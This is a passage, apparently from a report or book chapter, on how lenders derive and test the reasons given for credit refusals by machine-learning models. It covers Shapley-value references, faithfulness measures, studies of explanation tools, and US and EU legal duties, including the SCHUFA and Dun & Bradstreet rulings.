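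Regulation B gives little help in choosing between the two rankings. On an additive scorecard, correcting one factor improves the score by exactly that factor's shortfall, so the rankings agree and the conflict doesn't arise in the CFPB's examples. Shanklin and colleagues note that dividing a joint effect avoids counting it in full for several factors at once, but that the aims of educating applicants and exposing errors favour the factors whose correction would change the score most. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values needs to justify this choice on more than mathematical grounds. In my example of a score 3.5 above the threshold, the case for showing the correctable factors seems stronger, since the notice would otherwise omit every factor whose correction alone could reverse the refusal.

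### Which approved applicants to compare with

Nair and colleagues' method works with any reference, and they discuss several. A common choice is a profile with very favourable values on every predictor. A second option is the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest changes that would have been enough for approval. However, the boundary is itself an estimate, and using a different reference for each person is hard to explain to customers. A third option is the closest point on the boundary that can be reached by changing only the inputs the applicant can most easily improve.

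Their own example uses a favourable reference profile, with each predictor at its 75th percentile and a default probability of 0.016. One refused applicant had a default probability of 0.294, which is 0.22 log-odds above the threshold and 3.24 above the reference. About 93% of the difference that the procedure divided up was therefore the distance between a barely acceptable applicant and a very safe one, which has little to do with why the lender said no.

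Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the threshold. The lender has to explain in its notice why it refused an application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know where she fell short of the standard. The CFPB's first example uses a group close to the threshold. These are good reasons to prefer one, though the second example shows that the law does not require it.

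Even among people who barely passed, it matters a great deal whom the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto, who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, tested this with Burakov in October 2026. They simulated credit records with six groups of inputs: revolving credit such as cards, delinquency, age of the credit file, applications for new credit, instalment loans and public records. They deliberately included interactions between inputs. In each of five runs, they trained a model made of many small decision trees on 100,000 records and set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants.

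They then took 400 refused applicants per run and compared each with 50 people whose risk was at most 0.3 log-odds below the cutoff. They did this once with 50 people drawn at random from this band and once with the 50 in it who were most similar to the applicant, judged by how often the model's trees sorted them into the same final branch. For each applicant, they computed the Shapley values of the six groups against each of the 50 people and averaged them.

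Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. The most common change, affecting 11% of them, was from delinquency to revolving credit. Errors in the model had a much smaller effect. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the references fixed and replaced the trained model with the true formula used to simulate the defaults, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. Switching to either of two other tree-building packages changed it for 3–6%.

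One applicant shows how this happens. She had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit:

| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account at least 30 days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
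| Total difference in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used as much of their credit as she did, so her delinquency stood out and her utilisation didn't. Delinquency can contribute more than the total difference because other factors counted in her favour. The similar references had all paid late too, but her utilisation was higher than theirs. Sudjianto and Burakov picked her because the shift was unusually large. The 32% figure comes from simulated applicants, so a real lender's figure could be higher or lower.

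Both sets of contributions add up correctly, and Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice of reference to the lender. Random selection seems safer for a legal notice, because the CFPB's first example averages over applicants who just passed, without picking out those who resemble the person refused. Choosing references who resemble that person can also push the most obvious problem in their record down the list, because the references share it.

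### Evidence of risk is a different quantity

Sudjianto and Burakov's paper is mainly about "weight of evidence", a measure that a lender could easily mistake for a reason for refusal. Builders of traditional scorecards use it to express how much more common a characteristic is among people who defaulted than among people who repaid. Card utilisation of 85% gets the same value whether the applicant has a long, spotless file or a short one with recent late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov's conditional version measures how much the characteristic changes the odds of default once the rest of the applicant's record is known. If 10% of people with the same remaining record default, and learning the applicant's card utilisation raises this to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. The conditional weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81.

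Sudjianto and Burakov compared two ways of estimating how much a characteristic contributes to a prediction. The first trains one model with the characteristic and another without it, both on default outcomes. The second trains the model without the characteristic to predict the full model's probabilities instead. They simulated the defaults from a known formula, so they could check the estimates against the true values. The second method was more accurate for all six groups of inputs, with typical errors of 0.09–0.18 log-odds, compared with 0.15–0.21 for the first. They caution that this depends on the full model being accurate.

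The measure can help a credit analyst understand a file. For the applicant in the table, the true values were 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, so both were bad signs given the rest of her record. But these numbers describe how often people like her default, while a notice has to explain the score the lender's model gave her.

A version averaged over all orders can even point to a factor that has no direct effect. In one test, Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of instalment debt from the formula that generated the defaults. The conditional evidence for instalment debt fell to exactly zero, but the averaged evidence for refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because people with more instalment debt also tended to show other signs of financial stress. A model that matched the new formula would not use instalment debt, so a lender could not lawfully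 give instalment debt as a reason for refusal.

### From ranked factors to words

Only factors that counted against the applicant belong in the ranking, and a lender need not list four. In the Wells Fargo example, the age of the oldest account (1.93) and inquiries (1.17) together made up 96% of the difference from the reference for the applicant with a default probability of 0.294. Balances (0.13) and utilisation (0.02) came third and fourth, and listing them as principal reasons would lead the applicant to fix things that hardly mattered.

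The direction of an effect is easy to get wrong. The applicant in the simulation had an account more than 24 years old, and when she was compared with random references, the age of her file counted against her, because the simulation gave people with high utilisation a lower risk if their files were young. The standard phrase "Limited credit experience", from the CFPB's checklist, would therefore have been false. "Length of credit history" would have been accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that their history was too short. Upstart tries to prevent such errors by scoring whether a phrase such as "balances too high" fits the applicant's figures, and it picks another phrase if the first doesn't fit. Nair and colleagues would avoid much of the problem earlier, by requiring that a factor such as late payment always move a model's risk estimate in the same direction.

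A group of inputs may also need a more exact name. A large contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them (utilisation). The simulated applicant's balance was about twice that of the similar references, at nearly the same limit, which points to utilisation. FinRegLab describes a trade-off in how specific a reason should be. "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" lets someone who has never missed a mortgage payment spot an error at once, but it might lead others to put their mortgage ahead of their other debts, even if a serious delinquency on any account would lower their score about as much. Some lenders therefore choose a broader phrase, such as "recent delinquencies on credit accounts".

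Reasons based on missing data are harder to word. If an applicant leaves out her savings and the blank lowers her score, Upstart writes "lack of information regarding current savings and investments". This is more honest than implying her savings were too small. But it is close to the forbidden reason "missing information", so a lender that adopts the phrase should get legal advice first. A gap in the credit report is less of a problem, because the CFPB's checklist includes "No credit file".

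The notice can also identify the applicants used for comparison. Form C-3, the CFPB's sample for credit scoring, introduces its list with "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were", without specifying which applicants. A lender could add "who were narrowly approved" after "applicants" so that the recipient knows what standard the reasons refer to.

### What the law settles

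The rules require the stated reasons to include every principal factor and only factors that were actually scored. For additive models, they also endorse two complete methods of ranking the factors.

Much of the rest is up to the lender. It decides how to group the inputs, within the limits on how vague a reason can be, whether to compare the applicant with people who barely passed or with everyone, and how many reasons to give. When inputs interact, it also decides how to divide their joint effect among them.

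This freedom would let a lender try several references and keep whichever one removed an awkward reason from the notice, while still reporting every number accurately. To prevent this, the lender should fix its groups, reference and treatment of interactions before it refuses anyone, and apply them to every applicant. Fixing the reference also helps lenders that track how often each reason appears. FinRegLab reports that some do this because a sudden shift can reveal a change in the applicants or in the model's performance. They can interpret such a shift correctly only if the reference has stayed the same.

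## Testing whether the stated reasons match the model

A lender that has worked out its reasons step by step can still have the wrong ones, and there is no answer key. A complex model doesn't contain a list of reasons that anyone could compare with the notice. What a lender or an auditor can do is run checks that a wrong list would probably fail. Four are common, and all of them need little more than the ability to run the model:

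| Check | How to do it | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Change the factors | Give the named factors better values and run the model again | If the score hardly moves, other factors mattered more |
| Rerun the method | Compute the reasons again with the same model and data | Random sampling partly determines the reasons |
| Compare methods | Compute the reasons with a second method | One method is poor, or the two measure different things |
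| Compare models | Train another model that is just as accurate and compute its reasons | The reasons depend on arbitrary choices in training |

Rerunning the method is the easiest of the four checks to interpret. LIME and most SHAP software rely on random sampling, so if an applicant's fourth- and fifth-largest contributions are close, a second run may swap them. The lender can take more samples until the list stops changing. With about 20 factors or fewer, it can instead compute Shapley values exactly against a fixed reference, which removes this randomness.

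### Three measures that can disagree

There are several ways to change the factors and score the result. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures from the research literature. In all three, *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the applicant, and a higher score counts towards refusal.

Infidelity tests the sizes of feature attributions. The tester changes the inputs, uses the attributions to predict how far the score will move, and compares the prediction with what happens:

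$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here φ is the list of attributions, *I* is a random change to the inputs, and 𝔼 is the average over many such changes. Lower infidelity is better. In the simplest version, the tester sets one factor at a time to the reference's value and checks whether the score falls by that factor's attribution.

The other two measures ignore sizes and test only the set *R* of named factors:

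$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})\qquad\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

In *x*<sup>*R*</sup>, the named factors keep the applicant's values and all others take the reference's. In *x*<sup>∖*R*</sup>, the named factors take the reference's values and all others keep the applicant's. Sufficiency is how much of the score is lost when only the named factors keep the applicant's values, and it should be low. Comprehensiveness is how much is lost when the named factors are replaced, and it should be high.

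These measures can rank the same two notices in opposite orders. Take the applicant from the previous section whose short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to her log-odds of default but add nothing separately. A delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, so she is 9.5 above the reference in total. Compare two possible notices, each with two reasons:

| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
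|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 6.5 | 7 |

The first notice scores higher on sufficiency because delinquency and inquiries alone produce 5.5 of the 9.5, while delinquency and utilisation alone produce only 3. The second scores higher on comprehensiveness because correcting delinquency and utilisation removes 7.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can conflict in this way, using one model with four factors. The score is 20 when all four have the applicant's values and 0 when all four have the reference's. Resetting a single factor lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They then compare three sets of attributions, each of which yields a two-reason list:

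| | Attributions of factors 1–4 | Reasons listed | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each measure, as shown in bold. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of resetting any one factor. But its two listed factors produce a score of only 1 when the other two are reset, because most of factor 1's effect comes from its combination with factors 3 and 4.

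Shanklin and colleagues don't treat this as a fault in the measures. A list of factors can mean "these were enough for the refusal" or "without these the score would have been much better", and each measure tests one such claim, so the tester has to decide which claim the explanation makes. Infidelity tests the stated size of each factor's effect, which an adverse action notice doesn't give. Comprehensiveness is suited to exposing errors, since it measures how much the score would improve if every named factor were corrected. Sufficiency tests whether the listed reasons account for the refusal. A lender could reasonably compute both comprehensiveness and sufficiency and investigate any list that does badly on either.

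A test is worth very little if it repeats the calculation that produced the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo procedure's choice of reasons always gets the best possible result on a version of faithfulness correlation, another standard measure, if the tester weights the combinations of factors as the Shapley formula does. A vendor that reported this result would show only that its arithmetic was correct. An auditor should therefore ask which inputs the vendor changed, what it changed them to, and whether the test differs from the original calculation.

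### Nine tools on real credit files

Blattner and Spiess (2023), of Stanford's business school, ran such checks on credit bureau data with the non-profit FinRegLab for *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They said they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial explanation tools in consumer lending. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. The report keeps the companies' individual results anonymous.

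The data covered more than 600,000 Americans who applied for a credit card in 2011–12. The models predicted serious default within two years, which happened to about 15% of those with a known outcome. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs. Two complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost (a popular program that combines many decision trees), used all 652. The complex models were more accurate, scoring 0.860 and 0.871 against 0.802 and 0.820 for the simple ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

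The researchers refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and randomly selected 3,000 of those refused. They used every tool to identify the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal. Blattner and Spiess then tested faithfulness, which they call fidelity, in two ways.

In the neighbour test, they found another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would have approved that person. If it often would have, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they improved the four inputs where possible and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests with four inputs picked at random. The results, averaged over tools of the same type, were:

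| | Neighbours approved | Change in predicted risk, percentage points | Approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
| SHAP, largest adverse contributions | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| SHAP, largest adverse contributions | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Random inputs | 27% | +1 | 2% |

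On the complex models, LIME was barely better than chance. SHAP was much better, but only in the four tools that listed the inputs with the largest contributions towards refusal. Two other tools ranked SHAP values by size regardless of sign, and the worse of them let through 24% of neighbours. This ranking can list an input that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. A lender could make this mistake with a single line of code, and the notice would still look normal.

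On logistic regression, SHAP did better on the neighbours test and LIME did better on the perturbation test. The neighbours test resembles sufficiency, since it holds the named inputs fixed while the rest vary, and the perturbation test resembles comprehensiveness, since it changes the named inputs and leaves the rest alone. LIME probably did better on perturbation because it fits a straight line, which suits a model that is linear on the log-odds scale.

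Even the best tools changed the complex models' predictions very little. Blattner and Spiess say this is because many of the refused applicants were far above the threshold, the perturbations stayed within the range of the data, and any one input has little weight in a model with hundreds of them. When several inputs measure nearly the same thing, changing only one also understates the effect of a real improvement.

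A lender's list of four inputs could easily beat four random ones out of 652 and still leave out a principal reason. The researchers therefore also replaced each named input with the one most closely correlated with it. The SHAP tools that listed adverse contributions beat these substitutes on every complex model, while LIME did so only 56% of the time. This is better evidence, but it doesn't establish that the four named inputs contributed most. Blattner and Spiess say that, without a known right answer, they can only compare tools with one another and with such benchmarks.

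Four companies also brought their own models. Improving the named inputs got between 11% and 38% of refused applicants approved, depending on the model.

### How often the tools agreed

The same study counted how many of the four reasons two tools had in common when they explained the same refusal by the same model:

| Average number of shared reasons, out of four | Logistic regression | Complex models |
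|---|---|---|
| Pairs of SHAP tools listing adverse contributions | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| The same pairs, with inputs sorted into 14 categories | 2.71 | 2.25 |
| Pairs of LIME tools | 1.14 | 0.31 |

So two good tools, both built on SHAP, would typically give an applicant notices that differed in about half of their reasons. Blattner and Spiess attribute much of this difference to how detailed the reasons are. One tool may list mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late, but a notice would probably describe both as late payment. They conclude that most of the disagreement among the good tools disappears after accounting for broader categories and correlations.

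That seems too generous, because sorting inputs by what they measure, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency, raised agreement on the complex models only to 2.25 reasons out of four. Sorting them by type of loan raised it to 3.10, but that scheme had only four categories, and a notice that gave "credit card" as a reason would be too vague. The study sorted the inputs after the tools had chosen them, so tools that computed contributions for whole groups from the start might agree more often, or less.

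In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The paper also proposes ways to measure disagreement and calls for principled tests to tell a reliable explanation from an unreliable one when two conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets the developer control how much explanation methods disagree about a model when training it. A lender could use this to get a model whose stated reasons depend less on the choice of method. But agreement is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can share a mistake, such as an unsuitable reference. In the Stanford study, the more faithful tools did agree with one another more often, while the LIME tools agreed with almost no other tools. The neighbour and perturbation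 tests are therefore worth running even when methods agree, and especially when they disagree.

### What an attribution cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods and models, a feature's attribution does not imply how a small change in that feature would affect the decision. Readers tend to assume that it does. For example, if high utilisation contributed heavily to a refusal, they may conclude that using a little less credit would help.

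Suppose two credit models each use one factor, utilisation. An applicant uses 60% of her limit and the reference person uses 20%. Under model A, risk rises steadily with utilisation. Under model B, it rises to a peak at 45% and then declines. If both models put the applicant exactly 1 log-odds above the reference person, her Shapley value for utilisation is 1 in both. Cutting her utilisation to 55% would lower her risk under model A and raise it under model B, but she cannot tell from the Shapley value which model was used.

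The theorem generalises this. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that, like Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference from the reference. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate terms, each input's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP meets both conditions, as do Baseline Shapley and a method for neural networks called Integrated Gradients.
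2. The input can vary around the person's value, and at least part of the reference lies outside the small range that the question is about.
3. The model could have come from a rich family, one that includes models with any given behaviour near the person and straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide between two descriptions of the model near the person, such as "risk rises with this input" and "risk falls". Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second description when it is true, and specificity is the chance of accepting the first when it is true, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

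$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat it. For any behaviour near the person and any attribution, the proof constructs a model in the family that has both.

A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that raising the input would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that small changes in the input would leave the score unchanged. This means a notice based on SHAP isn't reliable advice on whether to raise or lower an input. The theorem doesn't make the notice false, though, because a notice has to identify what counted against the applicant, and both models in the example scored her utilisation as worse than the reference's.

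Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a guarantee about the worst case could matter little in practice if such models were rare. For one very simple family of curves, the attribution had the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and varied inputs by up to 10% of their range in either direction. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting the direction of the effect and at detecting whether there was much effect at all. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

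This looks like the reverse of the Stanford result, in which SHAP did well and LIME badly, but the two studies tested different things. Blattner and Spiess tested whether four inputs picked from hundreds mattered more than other inputs, while Bilodeau and colleagues looked at what a small change to a single input would do. A method can be good at picking out the inputs that set an applicant apart from approved borrowers but poor at predicting what happens if she changes one of them slightly.

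There are several ways around the theorem. If the model is linear, attributions give the right answer. For extremely small changes to a person's values, the model's slope at those values gives the right answer. A lender can also fix the direction of a feature's effect in advance, as the Wells Fargo researchers did, but the model may still be flat near a particular applicant, in which case a small improvement would not help her.

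*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another reason to group inputs. It proves a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple models when the inputs in one group are correlated. It also shows that attributions to whole groups can avoid the problem.

The most general remedy is to skip the attribution and run the model. Suppose the score can change by at most *L* times the change in an input. To find out whether moving one input by up to δ ever changes the score by ε or more, try *n* random values in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

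$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}$$

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs change together, reaching an estimated 20,000 or so for 90% with ten inputs. That is still feasible for a lender, which may already need up to a million runs to compute one applicant's Shapley values exactly, but the applicant has only the letter and cannot run the test.

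### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A lender can usually choose among many models that predict about equally well. In the Stanford study, XGBoost and the larger neural network had similar accuracy, but when the same SHAP tool explained both, only 30% of the reasons matched, or 1.2 out of four. For XGBoost and logistic regression, 25% matched. Part of the mismatch arises because the researchers defined "refused" by XGBoost's predictions, and another model might have approved some of the same people.

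Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found similar differences even when the models agreed on the outcome. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ markedly for a person on whom they agreed. On a German credit dataset, they generated counterfactual explanations for a typical applicant from one model, and fewer than half of these also held for a second model.

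Sudjianto and Burakov's 2026 simulation is more reassuring because switching between tree-building packages seldom changed the leading reason. But they grouped the inputs into six factors before computing anything, compared only leading reasons, and used models of the same general type, all of which make agreement more likely. Together, the studies suggest that a lender can retrain a similar model on broad factors without changing most people's main reason, but should expect many changes if it lists individual inputs or moves to a different kind of model.

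The stated reasons can still be faithful to the model. If two models use the data differently, accurate explanations of them should differ too, and Blattner and Spiess warn against treating agreement across models as a goal in itself. The law requires the lender to give the factors that its own model scored. But an applicant may well read "length of credit history" as a fact about her standing as a borrower, when an equally good model would have refused her for a different reason. Whether she could use that to challenge the decision is a separate question.

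People cannot judge a model by how sensible its explanations look. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer records, where it was 96% accurate, and another on the same records with randomly assigned diagnoses. The two classifiers' SHAP charts were hard to tell apart.

### When the explainer has something to lose

So far the lender has been trying to get its reasons right. Bordt and colleagues ask what happens when it would rather not. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for bugs, from adversarial ones, in which the person explaining and the person receiving the explanation want different things. A refused applicant may want to show that the bank discriminated against her, and the bank wants a decision that nobody can challenge. Their argument runs as follows:

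1. An explanation helps someone trust a decision, contest it or do better next time only if it is true.
2. A complex model usually has no single true reason for an output. There are only different summaries of how it behaves.
3. The provider therefore has to choose the method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data, and each choice can change the explanation.
4. Many of these choices are defensible, so a provider can pick an explanation that suits it, and no outsider can prove that another was more correct.
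5. To check an explanation at all, an examiner must be able to run the model. Once she can, she learns more by testing its decisions directly.

The evidence for the third step is strong. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction of an income model. One version of SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. Researchers have also shown that a provider can manipulate post hoc explanations.

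The fourth step is more open to challenge. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods. The Stanford results show why this matters: several tools that a lender might have bought in good faith did little better than chance. The law can narrow the choice further, though much less for a complex model than for an additive scorecard. Shanklin and colleagues build on Bordt and colleagues' work by asking which choices a particular setting justifies, but for adverse action notices they can settle only some of them. Even a lender that fixes its method before refusing anyone can choose the one that tends to produce the least awkward reasons.

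The fifth step is persuasive for regulators. An examiner who suspects discrimination should run her own set of test applicants through the model and compare the results across groups, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. She would learn more from this than from the lender's letters. But the step doesn't hold for the applicant, who has no access to the model and may need the letter to find errors in her credit report. The lender also has some interest in finding those errors, since it gains nothing by rejecting a good customer because of someone else's debts. The argument is therefore weaker when an explanation might reveal a mistake in the data than when it might reveal the lender's own wrongdoing.

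Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society that wants to leave users of complex models no discretion would have to ban those models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. They expected explanations of interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

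## What European and British law requires of an explanation

A US lender can meet its duty by naming the main factors behind a refusal. In the EU, a person may also have the right to learn how the system works and what part it played in the decision. Three laws give such a right, but they differ in how automated a decision must be for it to apply.

### Three overlapping rights

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
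|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Content | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | A clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
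| Who owes it | The controller, which decides how the data are used | The lender | The deployer, which uses the system |
| Who receives it | The person the data concern | The consumer | The affected person |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026 by its wording, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

The GDPR right works together with Article 22, which prohibits solely automated decisions of this kind unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the organisation must let the person request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

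The Consumer Credit Directive makes the explanation part of a right to human intervention, which also lets the consumer give the lender her view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. The directive takes effect through national laws, and it doesn't cover mortgages or loans of more than €100,000.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Łukasz Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* concludes that refused borrowers must therefore rely on the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 could still help someone if a loan officer read a score and then refused their mortgage application.

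### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay. After it gave a lender negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some data she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, so she went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

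The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, whether the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

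In December 2023 the CJEU (2023) ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effects depend on how much the scoring company's client relies on the score, and the ruling applies if the client "draws strongly" on it, a phrase that National Law Review quotes. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), uses the phrase "determining role".

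Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency produces it.

The ruling puts the GDPR duty on the party that knows how the score was calculated. It is less clear how strongly a client must rely on the score for the duty to apply. Automatically refusing everyone below a cutoff would surely be enough. If a loan officer weighs the score against payslips and sometimes approves people who score badly, perhaps neither the score nor the refusal is a solely automated decision.

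That argument does not arise under the Consumer Credit Directive, because its right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing. But the directive puts the duty on the lender, which may know as little about a score it has bought as OQ's lender did. A lender that buys scores should require the agency by contract to supply what it needs for an explanation.

### What has to be explained

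In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to add to what it had already told her.

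The agency lost in 2019. The Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand how the agency had arrived at her score. It had told her little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". CK sued again after Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had given her no further information.

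The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to advise on what information CK should receive. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. For a points table, that would be enough to recompute the score by hand. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. There was reason to check it, because the information the agency gave CK indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal indicated the opposite.

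In February 2025 the court in Luxembourg gave its answer, CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A person can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The judges reached this in three steps:

1. They compared the language versions of the GDPR. Where the English text has "meaningful", some versions have words closer to "useful" or "relevant" and others stress importance. The judges treated these senses as complementary. "Logic" likewise covers both procedure and principles.
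2. Article 12 of the GDPR requires information to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, in plain language.
3. The main purpose of the right is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

A complex formula fails this test, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A model's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and, as the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds, how it used them.

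The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. They left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough for CK. They also held that the agency would have to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the one she had been shown.

### Trade secrets

According to the CJEU, an organisation that considers part of the explanation a trade secret, or finds that it contains other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austria had a rule that normally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU found this rule incompatible with the GDPR because a country may not fix the outcome of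 that balancing in advance.

This procedure also makes it easier to check whether an explanation is true. An authority that receives the factors and weights can compare them with what the agency told CK. If the authority also gets access to the model, it can test whether the explanation is faithful.

### The older dispute

Before this judgment, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Its binding articles refer to "meaningful information", and only recital 71, part of the non-binding introduction, mentions an explanation of the decision reached. Górski recounts that some scholars therefore saw only a limited right to be informed. The Amsterdam court of appeal required disclosure of only the general weights that applied to everyone, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, had however argued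 in SCHUFA for disclosure of both the general weights and the reasons for the individual result.

The 2025 judgment established that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and how it produced the result in their own case. An organisation that discloses only general weights is therefore unlikely to comply. The national courts had better support for holding that people need not be able to recalculate their scores. The judgment concerned decisions that fall under Article 22, so it didn't settle what the GDPR requires when a human makes the decision with the help of a score.

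### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 was also written for decisions of that kind. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed many duties for high-risk systems. Its text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 was not postponed, because it is in Chapter IX and the amendment neither changes nor mentions it. The recitals published by the Council of the EU (2026) confirm that the general date stayed the same.

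But two other provisions may keep it from taking effect for now. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. One could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

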